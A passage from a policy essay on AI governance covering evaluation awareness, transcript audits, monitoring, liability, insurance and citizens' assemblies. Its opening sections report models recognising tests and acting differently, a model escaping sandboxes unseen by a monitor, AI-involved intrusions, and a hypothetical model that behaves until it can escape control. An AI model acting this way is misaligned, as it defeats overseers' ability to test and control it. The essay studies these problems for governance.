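With little extra work, evaluators can also run the same test with and without clues that it is a test, as peralice did, and report the difference. Developers do not always report this comparison. Using tools that read Mythos 5.2's internal states, Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the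 model's behaviour.

An auditor with access to a model's internals can also check whether the model distinguishes a test from real use. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.3 model. The probes could separate test prompts from prompts in real use, so the model's internal activity carried information about the difference, whether or not that information affected its behavior. An auditor could use such a probe to discard unconvincing tests. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to internals because models can recognize tests. Evaluators with an ordinary customer's access could see only the model's answers.

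Records of what models have done are harder to game, provided someone searches them well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found the three intrusions it disclosed in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The company missed a fourth, from January, until August, when it found the relevant transcripts while collecting material to share with METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. This is a good argument for audits, because preparing for an outside review uncovered an incident that the company's own search had missed.

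An AI system can monitor another model and raise an alarm, but such monitoring is getting less reliable. According to 凤凰网, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempted escapes from the weakest of AISI's simulated sandboxes succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The figure excludes the many runs in which the model refused to try. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening faster than AISI had expected.

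Developers can also use a model's training as evidence about its risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies partly on experience with earlier models and on an assessment of the training process, and lists undetected test awareness among its limitations. Outsiders can't evaluate this kind of evidence without the training records, so it is most useful in an audit with deep access.

An auditor can check some safeguards without trusting the model's behaviour. The auditor can try to reach the internet from a test network, or call a surprise drill to see how quickly staff can shut down an agent. These checks examine the company's equipment and procedures, so a model can't distort the results by behaving well when it suspects a test.

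## Liability and insurance

An auditor can find a weak safeguard, but fixing it costs the developer money. Liability gives the developer a financial reason to fix it before anyone gets hurt, because the developer expects to pay for any resulting harm. It does this without requiring an official to approve the product first.

### How the prospect of damages creates care

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) compares the two main liability rules. Under strict liability, whoever causes an accident pays for the harm, however careful they were. Under negligence, they pay only if they took less care than a court thinks they should have.

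Suppose a product has a 10% chance of causing $100 million of harm. Spending $2 million on safety cuts the chance to 4%, and spending $5 million cuts it to 3%. The cost of safety plus the expected harm is $10 million if the firm spends nothing, $6 million if it spends $2 million and $8 million if it spends $5 million, so $2 million is the best amount to spend. Under strict liability, the firm pays for both safety and harm, so it chooses to spend $2 million. Under negligence, it makes the same choice if the court sets the standard of care at that level, because a firm that meets the standard owes no damages.

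A court applying strict liability has to measure only the harm, while under negligence it must also work out how much care was worth taking. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that in practice courts mostly compare a firm with the best practices of its industry, so an industry with low standards can keep its liability low.

A negligence rule also lets a firm do too much of a dangerous activity, as long as it takes care. In the example, $4 million of expected harm remains after the best precaution. If the product earns $5 million before safety spending, a firm under the negligence rule sells it and makes $3 million, although society has a net loss of $1 million. A strictly liable firm would keep it off the market. For AI, the equivalent decision might be whether to train a model at all, which a court deciding a negligence case would probably not examine.

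### Shavell's four conditions

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) gives four factors for choosing between liability and safety rules: whether firms or officials know more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the firm, which is an advantage if the firm knows more than the regulator. AI developers know more about their models than officials do, though neither can forecast a catastrophe well.

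A firm may escape a lawsuit because the harm appears years later, or because nobody can trace it. Courts normally hold a defendant liable only if it more likely than not caused the harm. If an attacker was equally likely to have got help from any of four models, each has a 25% chance of being the cause, and no developer pays. A court could instead charge each developer a quarter of the damages, as some American courts did with drug makers when nobody could tell whose pills a patient had taken. If a firm pays for only one harm in five, a court could also restore its incentive to prevent harm by setting damages at five times the harm.

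Courts spend nothing on accidents that never happen, whereas a regulator has to inspect safe firms too. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs come to at least a dollar for every dollar that victims receive. Ordinary insurance compensates people much more cheaply, so the main justification for liability has to be that it prevents harm.

By these criteria, liability works well when a coding agent wipes a customer's files, because the customer notices, knows whom to sue, and can probably collect. It works much less well for a catastrophe, mainly because the firm could not pay for the damage.

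### A firm that cannot pay

Suppose a developer has $10 billion in assets and a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. A $1 billion precaution would halve that risk, reducing the expected harm to society by 0.5% of $1 trillion, or $5 billion. But the developer can lose only its $10 billion, so its own expected loss would fall by just $50 million. It doesn't buy the precaution, although society would come out $4 billion ahead. Economists call such a firm "judgment-proof". Raising the damages wouldn't change its decision, because it can't pay even the original amount.

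The developer would need $200 billion at stake for the precaution to pay for itself. Bankruptcy would also cost its owners future profits, so a valuable company may be more careful than one would expect from its current assets alone. But Trout cites a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a firm that is more likely to fail commercially than to lose a ruinous lawsuit takes even less care than one would expect from its limited assets.

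Trout asks whether AI companies could survive a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet and Microsoft easily could, but many start-ups probably could not. These figures date from mid-2025, and some start-ups have grown much larger since. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. Trout concludes that insolvency is not the main reason the leading developers take too little care. That seems right for a $20 billion accident, but the liability from a $1 trillion accident would exceed the net assets of any company Trout considers.

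### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large to compensate. Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages when a developer causes a smaller harm that could have been much worse, so that developers pay for the risk before a disaster happens.

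If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, the developer in the example, which has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, can expect ten near misses. If a court awards $1 billion for each, the developer expects to pay $10 billion, which equals the expected harm and is about the most it can pay. A precaution that halves both the near misses and the risk of catastrophe now saves the developer $5 billion, so it is worth buying for $1 billion. But if there are only ten near misses per catastrophe, each award has to be $100 billion, which is more than the developer can pay, so it is judgment-proof again.

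American law would also have to change. Courts generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. A near miss that did $1 million of damage might therefore bring a penalty of several million dollars, but not $1 billion.

Some dangers may give no warning. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes a model that serves its users faithfully until it has a chance to escape human control. In a post for LawAI, a legal research group, Weil accepts that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks of this kind. A forum discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* adds that developers might eliminate near misses without making a catastrophe much less likely. A developer could, for example, train a model to stop committing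 the small break-ins that people notice without changing what it would do given a better opportunity. The suggested remedy is to set the highest damages for near misses whose prevention would also prevent the catastrophe. To do this, a court would need a good theory of how near misses and catastrophes are connected, which researchers don't yet have.

### When insurers reduce risk

Compulsory insurance makes developers pay a yearly premium for a remote risk. If the insurer can see how careful a developer is, the developer can lower its premium by taking more care, even against harms too large for it to pay for on its own.

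Adding $20 billion of insurance to the example raises the amount at stake to $30 billion. Halving the risk then saves the developer $150 million, three times as much as before but still far less than the precaution costs. So premiums alone would not give the developer enough financial reason to take this precaution.

Besides setting prices, insurers can inspect a company, refuse to cover it, insist on particular safeguards or pay for safety research. Car insurers, for example, fund an institute that crash-tests vehicles. But insurance can also make people careless, because the insurer pays for the accident. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, tries to identify when insurance does more to improve safety than to encourage carelessness.

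Insurers can help only if there is a problem for them to correct. Trout thinks there usually is one when catastrophes hurt outsiders, who can't protect themselves as customers can by avoiding a product they know to be dangerous. In AI, developers are racing for market share, and they may underfund safety research because rivals can copy the results. One careless company could also ruin the industry's reputation.

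Insurers must then find it worthwhile to reduce the risk. They put more effort into this when they hold a few large policies than when they hold thousands of small ones. Specialised insurers and mutuals, which belong to their policyholders, have the best records. Liability should also be clear and preferably strict, because otherwise an insurer may find it cheaper to help its clients avoid blame. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers hired lawyers who concealed damaging information.

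Trout expects little from a broad requirement to carry about $100 million of cover, because insurers would exclude catastrophes if they could and otherwise mostly wait for claims data. Trout instead proposes that only the few leading developers should have to insure, for at least $2 billion each and only against named catastrophes. They could not use their own subsidiaries as insurers. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6–10% of the maximum payout for cover of a few hundred million dollars, but Trout expects the market to fail much beyond $500 million. The government would therefore have to encourage the developers to form a mutual insurer or make insurers pool the risk.

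Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can tell which AI developers are safer. Trout replies that even a crude premium, based on a company's size and the industries it serves, would discourage it from deploying AI too widely. But such a premium would not reward a developer for being more careful than a similar rival, which is the main thing insurance is supposed to do. To encourage that care, the insurer would have to rely on inspections and conditions, much as a regulator does.

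### Pooled cover for nuclear power

In the 1950s American utilities were reluctant to build reactors without insurance, and insurers would not offer it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to carry insurance, placed liability for accidents on them, capped that liability, and committed the government to paying for some of the damage beyond their policies. Insurers responded by pooling their money in what is now American Nuclear Insurers. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with a second layer of cover, under which every reactor operator contributes if the damage from one operator's accident exceeds its policy. The two layers now provide about $16 billion, or 1.6% of the harm in the $1 trillion example.

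Nuclear insurers seem to have judged the risk well. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of operating a reactor. A government report had estimated once in 20,000 years, but later accident data fit the insurers' estimate better. The insurers also inspect plants and charge riskier ones more, and their ratings correlate with the nuclear regulator's reports.

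This record doesn't show how many accidents the insurers prevented, because the government licenses and inspects the same plants. Insurance also didn't prevent the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Trout points out that the operators created an effective body to police one another only after that accident, although they were already liable for part of the cost of each other's accidents. They owed nothing under this arrangement until an accident happened, so a pool for AI developers would probably work better if it charged them in advance.

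### Evidence from other fields

One of the clearest results comes from underground fuel tanks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011) found that leaks fell by more than 20% after a US state stopped using a public fund to pay for cleaning them up and station owners had to buy private insurance, with premiums that depended on the risk. Judson Boomhower (2019) found that small oil and gas producers in Texas produced less and did less environmental damage once the state made it harder for them to escape liability through bankruptcy.

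The evidence on cars is mixed. In some US states, injured drivers mostly claim from their own insurers instead of suing, and Trout reports no conclusive evidence that these no-fault systems cause more accidents. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found that wider car insurance made drivers less careful. Drivers who agreed to let an insurer monitor them, however, became about 30% safer. Greater product liability sometimes has little or no effect on safety, perhaps because firms already fear losing customers. But Rogers' study of medical devices found that injuries fell after manufacturers lost some of their protection in court.

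Liability seems to work best when those who cause harm would otherwise not have to pay for it and their insurers can see what they do. All these studies concern accidents common enough to be counted, so they provide little evidence about a catastrophe that has never happened.

### AI liability law in 2026

The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022. Victims who had to prove a developer's fault would have gained access to evidence, and courts could have presumed in some cases that the fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

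The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the producer was careless. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link too difficult to prove, a court can presume it. Only individuals can claim, mainly for death, injury, and damage to private property or data, so a company such as Hugging Face could not use the directive to recover the cost of a break-in. In most cases a producer can avoid liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, which may be a common defence for AI.

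The United States has no general AI liability statute, so plaintiffs rely mostly on state law, though a proposed federal duty of care could change that. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". It also faces more than a dozen private suits.

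Lawsuits by states partly solve the problem of injurers who escape liability, because an attorney general can sue even when no single victim has the money or evidence to do so. But these suits mostly concern harm to a product's own users. California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in is a better test of whether developers will pay for harm to third parties.

### Liability or licensing

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people. Weil disagrees with Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see liability mostly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. According to a Harvard College talk notice (2026), Weil's full framework combines strict liability and punitive damages with insurance requirements that increase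 with a model's dangerous capabilities.

The best argument for preferring strict liability to licensing is that a court can measure harm after it happens, whereas a licensing authority has to predict how dangerous a model is, using tests that the model may recognise as tests. Strict liability leaves that prediction to the developer. This is an advantage for moderate harms, but waiting is a poor plan for harms that nobody can reverse or pay for. Liability also misses some indirect effects. Weil gives the example of a laboratory whose progress leads its rivals to hurry and take less care, since a court could not reasonably hold that laboratory responsible for the harm its rivals then cause.

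Courts also make mistakes, which makes lawsuits unpredictable. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) argues that this unpredictability discourages useful as well as dangerous activity. It suggests that regulators should set safety standards in advance, and that firms that comply should face smaller penalties or sometimes none. For AI, smaller penalties seem wiser than immunity, because today's standards are immature and a developer with immunity would have little reason to do more than they require.

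*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that using liability and regulation together is generally best, since regulators know too little and injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay. In the $1 trillion example, a regulator that knew about the $1 billion precaution could require it. The developer would still be liable for smaller harms the regulator had not thought of.

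## Public deliberation

Licensing, audits and liability depend on somebody deciding how much risk is acceptable. Scientists can estimate how large a risk is, but that doesn't make them authorities on whether other people should have to bear it. Elected representatives can decide, although few of their voters have time to study any particular technology. Public deliberation gives a small group of ordinary people that time, in the hope that they will reach the conclusions most other people would reach if they studied it too.

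### How a citizens' assembly works

The organisers usually invite thousands of people at random, then draw lots among those who accept, with quotas so that the group matches the population in characteristics such as age, sex and region. This two-stage lottery was the most common selection method among the 289 deliberative exercises compared in *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020), a report by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

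The lottery is only partly random. If 10,000 invitations produce 400 volunteers, 96% of those invited have excluded themselves, and the volunteers probably have more free time or more interest in politics. Paying members and covering childcare reduces this problem somewhat. The quotas matter because the groups are small. A simple draw for 40 places has about a one in eight chance of including no one from a minority that makes up 5% of the population.

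Members read briefing material, question experts and interest groups with opposing views, and can ask for more information. They then talk in small groups, with a facilitator who offers no opinions and makes sure everyone gets to speak. Finally, they write recommendations. A common rule of thumb is that about 80% of members should be able to accept each one. The OECD recommends at least four full days of meetings, organisers who work independently of the government, and a public commitment by the government to respond. According to the Irish Citizens' Assembly's website, the recommendations in Ireland are not binding, but the government and parliament promise in advance to answer them in detail.

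An opinion poll records what people think before they have looked into a question. A public consultation accepts comments from anybody, so people with strong views tend to dominate it. The Irish assembly of 2016–18 received 13,075 submissions about abortion, and its 99 members read a random sample of 300, which kept the best-organised campaigns from taking over the discussion. Stakeholder meetings usually invite people because of their work or their interest in the subject. One such event brought together 99 people in Edinburgh in spring 2026. The University of Edinburgh publicised the resulting report under the title *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, but the event itself was not a citizens' assembly. Scientists' own meetings have the most expertise, but the people there often want to do the research in question.

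Participants in a deliberative poll learn about and discuss an issue, as they would in an assembly, but they don't have to agree on anything. They fill in the same confidential questionnaire before and after, and the organisers measure how their answers change.

### Whether discussion changes minds

The best-known deliberative poll is America in One Room, which took place in Dallas in September 2019. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) describe how 526 registered voters from around the United States spent a long weekend discussing 47 policy proposals. They met in groups of about 13 and questioned panels of experts. A control group of 844 voters answered essentially the same questionnaire but received no briefing and joined no discussions.

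Republicans and Democrats began far apart on 26 of the proposals. One was to admit fewer refugees, which 65% of Republicans supported before the weekend and 34% after it. On a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour), the Republicans' average fell from 7.05 to 4.72 and the Democrats' from 3.30 to 2.39. The gap between the parties shrank from 3.75 points to 2.33 because both moved towards opposing the proposal and Republicans moved further. The control group hardly changed.

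The follow-up study, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues' *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), reports that participants moved right on the economy, which gives some reason to doubt that the briefing material leaned left. The table shows participants' average positions on the 26 divisive proposals, from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Policy area | Before | End of the weekend | Ten months later |
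|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Health | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |

Most of the change had disappeared after ten months, and little of the rest remained when participants were compared with the control group. Participants still differed from the control group in how they voted a year later, which Fishkin and colleagues attribute to greater political engagement. They also argue that a government asking for advice needs people's judgment while the arguments are fresh, so it doesn't matter much if their opinions later drift back. That seems right, since a juror who has forgotten the evidence a year later may still have reached a sound verdict. But the drift means an assembly can't be relied on to build lasting support for a policy, even among its own members.

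Some caution about this research is sensible. James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll and has promoted it for decades. Deliberative Democracy Digest's *Risks and lessons from the deliberative wave* warns that many academics in the field are both researchers and advocates, and that published cases lean towards successes. Of the 89 exercises for which the OECD had information about evaluation, only 7% were evaluated independently. The most common method was asking participants what they thought of the experience.

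### Whether governments act on the advice

The OECD could find out what happened to the recommendations in 55 cases, less than a fifth of the exercises in the study. Authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations in 76% of these cases, all of them in 36%, and none in 11%. But much of the data came from a network whose members organise or advocate deliberation. Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues (2022), in *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy*, draw the much bleaker conclusion from the research literature that such exercises have mostly had little effect because politicians pick the recommendations they like.

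Both accounts could be partly right, since about half of the OECD's cases were local. A council that asks residents about a budget often intends to use the answer, while national governments asking about divisive questions have more to lose. In Melbourne in 2014, for instance, 43 residents advised on the city's ten-year, A$5 billion financial plan, and the council accepted 10 of their 11 recommendations.

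France's Citizens' Convention for Climate shows how such a promise can weaken. President Emmanuel Macron set it up in 2019 after the "yellow vest" protests and said its proposals would go "without filters" to parliament, a referendum or the regulators. Its 150 citizens produced 149 proposals over nine months, at a cost of €6.7 million. Macron undertook to follow up 146 of them, but *Deliberating on climate action* (2021) described the promise as increasingly questionable while officials were still discussing how to carry it out.

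The consultancy Carbone 4, in its *Climate law analysis*, found that the government had included 18 of the convention's proposals unchanged, partly adopted 105 and left out 26. Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025), in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate*, count 20% as implemented and another 51% as implemented in a modified form. They regard this as more influence than people generally assume, while Carbone 4 considers the outcome far short of expectations. They disagree mostly about how much credit a diluted proposal deserves. The government preferred incentives to regulation and responded better to detailed recommendations. Some of the measures were new to the political debate, so the citizens did more than endorse existing plans.

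Organisers can also influence an assembly by choosing what it hears and in what order. A group of 30 researchers, including Giraudet, observed the French convention and found that its governance committee significantly framed the discussion. The citizens still kept enough independence to take a carbon tax off the agenda. Their larger failure was that they won little support from the wider public. They saw the public as a possible obstacle to a coherent plan and declined to put their proposals to a referendum.

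Any change to Ireland's constitution requires a referendum, so the wider public had to take part. A convention that met from 2012 to 2014 recommended same-sex marriage, and 62% of voters approved it in May 2015, according to Carnegie UK's *Citizens Assembly of Ireland* (2026). The assembly that followed recommended changing the constitution's ban on abortion, and voters agreed in 2018. An exit poll found that 66% of voters had heard of the assembly.

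The less famous recommendations fared worse. David Farrell, who led the research on both bodies, listed the results as of July 2018 in the Irish Politics Forum's *What happens after a citizens assembly*. Of the ten topics the convention had considered, the government had rejected its advice on one (economic and social rights) and made no apparent progress on another (women's participation in politics). It had also not replied to the assembly's report on ageing after seven months. A commenter on Farrell's post argues that the assemblies merely gave politicians cover for referendums that junior coalition partners already wanted. Even if that is true, the cover was useful, because politicians had argued about abortion for years without resolving it.

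A government can also take up an assembly's topic but weaken its recommendation. In March 2024 Irish voters rejected two constitutional amendments, on the family and on care. According to I-CONnect's *The future for citizens’ assemblies in Ireland*, the wording of the care amendment had departed from the assembly's recommendation and seemed designed to avoid an enforceable duty on the state. A promise to reply to recommendations in detail at least makes such changes easier to spot.

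### Recombinant DNA, from Asilomar to Cambridge

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. Some worried that they might create a dangerous microbe by accident. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking their colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments, and researchers largely complied.

About 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should happen next. Nearly all were scientists, with a few lawyers and some reporters. They agreed that most work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk, for instance by using weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside. They also agreed to postpone the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976, then relaxed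 them over the following years as no evidence of harm appeared.

The scientists at Asilomar acted quickly and restrained themselves. But the organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda, and nobody represented the towns around the laboratories. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists had been making public policy in private. The good safety record doesn't settle whether he was right, because the experiments may have been fairly safe all along.

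One of those towns, Cambridge, Massachusetts, soon objected. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory there for moderately risky recombinant DNA work, and in the summer of 1976 the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held heated public hearings. The city council asked the universities to pause such work, and the city manager appointed a review board of eight residents, none of them a molecular biologist. The members included a doctor, two nurses, a structural engineer and a man who ran a heating-oil business.

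The board spent more than 100 hours hearing testimony and preparing its report. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra safeguards such as staff training and checks on whether the bacteria escaped. In February the council put the main recommendations into an ordinance, the first American law on recombinant DNA. Many biotechnology companies later set up in the city. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would have attracted them anyway, but the rules evidently didn't keep them away.

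The Cambridge case is the best answer to the objection that lay people know too little. The board members had to judge whether the experts' answers held up under questioning and whether the remaining risk was one their neighbours should accept. They did not have to work out from scratch how bacteria behave. The pause lasted about seven months. But the city manager chose the members, so the board was not a citizens' assembly, and a manager with a strong opinion could have chosen a less careful group.

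### Consensus conferences and "GM Nation?"

Denmark made this kind of review routine. The Danish Board of Technology, which parliament had created to assess new technologies, held its first consensus conference on gene technology in 1987. Such a conference has about 14 lay members. The organisers select them from volunteers in a larger sample, as Fishkin and colleagues explain. The members prepare over two weekends, decide which questions matter and help choose the experts. They question the experts in public over several days and then write a report, in which the experts may correct only factual errors. Because the members set the questions, the organisers have less power to frame the result.

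Parliament received the reports and sometimes followed them. After the 1987 conference it kept gene technology in animals out of a national research programme, and after the 1989 conference it limited the irradiation of food to dried spices. It is unclear how far the conferences caused these decisions, since some members of parliament already had doubts. The arrangement also depended on political goodwill. The government withdrew the board's public funding in 2011, and the board survived as an independent foundation.

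Britain tried to involve far more people in 2003, when the government had to decide whether farmers could grow genetically modified (GM) crops. A public debate called "GM Nation?" was open to everybody for six weeks. People held about 675 meetings and returned almost 37,000 questionnaires. More than half of the respondents said they did not ever want GM crops grown in Britain.

Those respondents had chosen to take part, and many already had strong views. Tom Horlick-Jones, Nick Pidgeon and their colleagues evaluated the debate and compared it with a survey of 1,363 people, in which only about a third opposed GM food and a similar share neither supported nor opposed it. The organisers had expected something like this self-selection problem, so they also recruited 77 people with no previous involvement to discuss the subject in small groups. As these people learned more, they saw more possible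 benefits but also became more worried. This suggests that the open meetings exaggerated the strength of public opposition but correctly showed which way opinion leaned.

In March 2004 the government rejected a general ban and approved one variety of GM maize in principle, under conditions. It refused GM beet and oilseed rape because field trials had shown that growing them harmed wildlife. The maker of the maize withdrew it within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. The field trials explain the government's decision better than the debate does. Officials had never said how much weight they would give to the public's answer, so people who had returned a questionnaire could reasonably doubt that it had made any difference.

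### Mirror life

Scientists were again the first to warn about mirror life. In December 2024 a group of 38 published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*, with a technical report of about 300 pages. They argued that immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, and that the viruses and other organisms that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack them. They recommended that nobody create such bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for the work. Some of the group had hoped to make a mirror cell themselves, and one of these, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had given up her project.

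Scientists and policy experts continued the discussion in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. However, the original article was not binding, and the participants in these discussions were again mostly specialists.

That is less of a problem here than it was at Asilomar. Hardly anyone would gain from a living mirror bacterium, so there is little conflict of values for the public to settle once it accepts the scientists' account of the danger. It is harder to decide which work on mirror molecules to allow, since patients who need new medicines might accept more risk than other people. A lay panel could usefully advise on that trade-off, and there is probably time to hold one before anyone could make the organism.

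### Asking the public how AI should behave

Most public deliberation about AI so far has concerned how a model should treat people. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot, meaning a list of principles that the company uses in training. Participants submitted 1,127 short statements online and voted on one another's. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that about half of the ideas in the resulting constitution matched those in Anthropic's own. The researchers trained one small model on each constitution, and the model trained on the public's version showed less social bias in tests while doing about as well in language and mathematics.

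The exercise changed a model, but only an experimental one. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. The participants never met, heard evidence or discussed anything, so the exercise was closer to a well-sampled consultation than to an assembly.

Meta held something closer to a deliberative poll in October 2023. Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford University helped to organise online discussions among 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Majorities in every country accepted chatbots acting like humans as long as users knew they were talking to a machine. Meta chose the topic and was free to ignore the results. A company can gain good publicity from such a forum whatever it does afterwards. An easy test of its commitment is whether it publishes, before the forum begins, which decisions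 are open and when it will respond.

Taiwan's digital ministry was a partner of the Collective Intelligence Project, which calls its exercises "alignment assemblies". In March 2024 the ministry convened about 450 citizens online to discuss fraud and false information, including advertisements that used AI to imitate celebrities. They favoured making platforms verify who was paying for an advertisement, and a law passed that July included such duties. The government already wanted to act against scams, so the citizens may mainly have shown it how strict a law the public would accept. Still, Taiwan passed the law about four months after the discussion, much less time than the French convention took to produce its proposals.

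AI could also make the discussions themselves cheaper. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Members of small groups wrote their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted statements that the whole group might accept, predicted how each member would rank them and selected the most widely acceptable one. The members criticised it, and the model revised it.

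Participants preferred the AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups became less divided. The human mediators were other participants, not trained professionals, so a skilled facilitator might have done better. The process also involved no experts and no conversation. An AI mediator looks useful for summarising hundreds of small groups, but whoever runs the model could tilt the summaries in ways that members would struggle to notice. An AI company should probably not supply the mediator for an assembly about its own products.

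### Power over whether to build it

Assemblies in 2025 and 2026 have mostly dealt with the use of AI by public bodies and in daily life. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 residents chosen by lot spent three weekends discussing how their local government should use AI. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. In November 2025, another 40 people met in French-speaking Switzerland and made 20 proposals, which appear in the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). EPFL is a technical university that develops AI, so it has a stake in the subject as well as expertise.

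These groups have seen promise in the technology as well as risks. A jury of 24 people in Ireland finished its work in December 2024, and its report called AI in health care "a defining opportunity" while asking for strong legislation, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). An Irish parliamentary committee has since recommended a national assembly on AI twice, first in the report covered by Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics* and again in June 2026. In Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the committee's vice chair was still urging the government to set one up.

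None of these exercises gave citizens a say in whether a company should train a more powerful model, which is a different kind of power from helping to choose a chatbot's principles. A person might want a chatbot to be polite and unbiased, and also want nobody to build its successor yet. A company that asks only about the chatbot won't find out about the second opinion, however carefully it selects the sample.

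*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly to address that question for the whole world. Hélène Landemore is a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang was the minister behind Taiwan's assembly. They note that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace in September 2026, but that neither companies nor countries want to slow down alone. Landemore and Tang think each would gain from a shared slowdown if it could trust the others to keep to it. Outside evaluators can check what a company is doing, but they won't reassure a rival if the company engages them and writes the risk limits they use. Landemore and Tang therefore want an assembly that represents humanity and is independent of both governments and companies.

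Such an assembly could plausibly say how much risk people will accept and what they would want in return. It could not detect a hidden training run, so it would have to rely on the evaluators for that. Choosing its members by fair lottery would also be difficult, because the lottery would have to reach people in countries whose governments might forbid it or pressure those who took part. Other proposals are more modest. Connected by Data, a campaign group, set out five designs in 2024, including citizens' reviews of AI summits and scientific reports. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign wants assemblies to feed into international talks.

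Speed is a serious difficulty for any deliberative body. An assembly that takes nine months would often finish after companies had replaced the model it was discussing. It would do better to leave individual models to a regulator and decide longer-lasting questions, such as what chance of catastrophe is too high or which abilities companies should need permission to develop. A permanent assembly could revisit its answers as the evidence changed. The OECD's *Innovative citizen participation* reports that the number of deliberative bodies with a continuing legal or institutional role rose from 22 to 41 between 2020 and 2023, mostly at local or regional level.

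An assembly also needs someone with the power to act on its decisions. The eight residents of Cambridge could affect Harvard's laboratory because the city council could turn their advice into law. For frontier AI, a legislature could promise in advance to vote on an assembly's recommendations by a fixed date, and require companies to delay any disputed training run until the vote. Without a commitment of this kind, a company could continue training while the assembly deliberated.

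## Regulators and legislatures: powers, capture and accountability

A regulator normally has to hold companies to a limit on acceptable risk, whoever sets that limit. A legislature creates the regulator and supervises it. A regulator may be too weak to control the companies, may come to serve them, or may abuse its power over them.

### What a regulator needs

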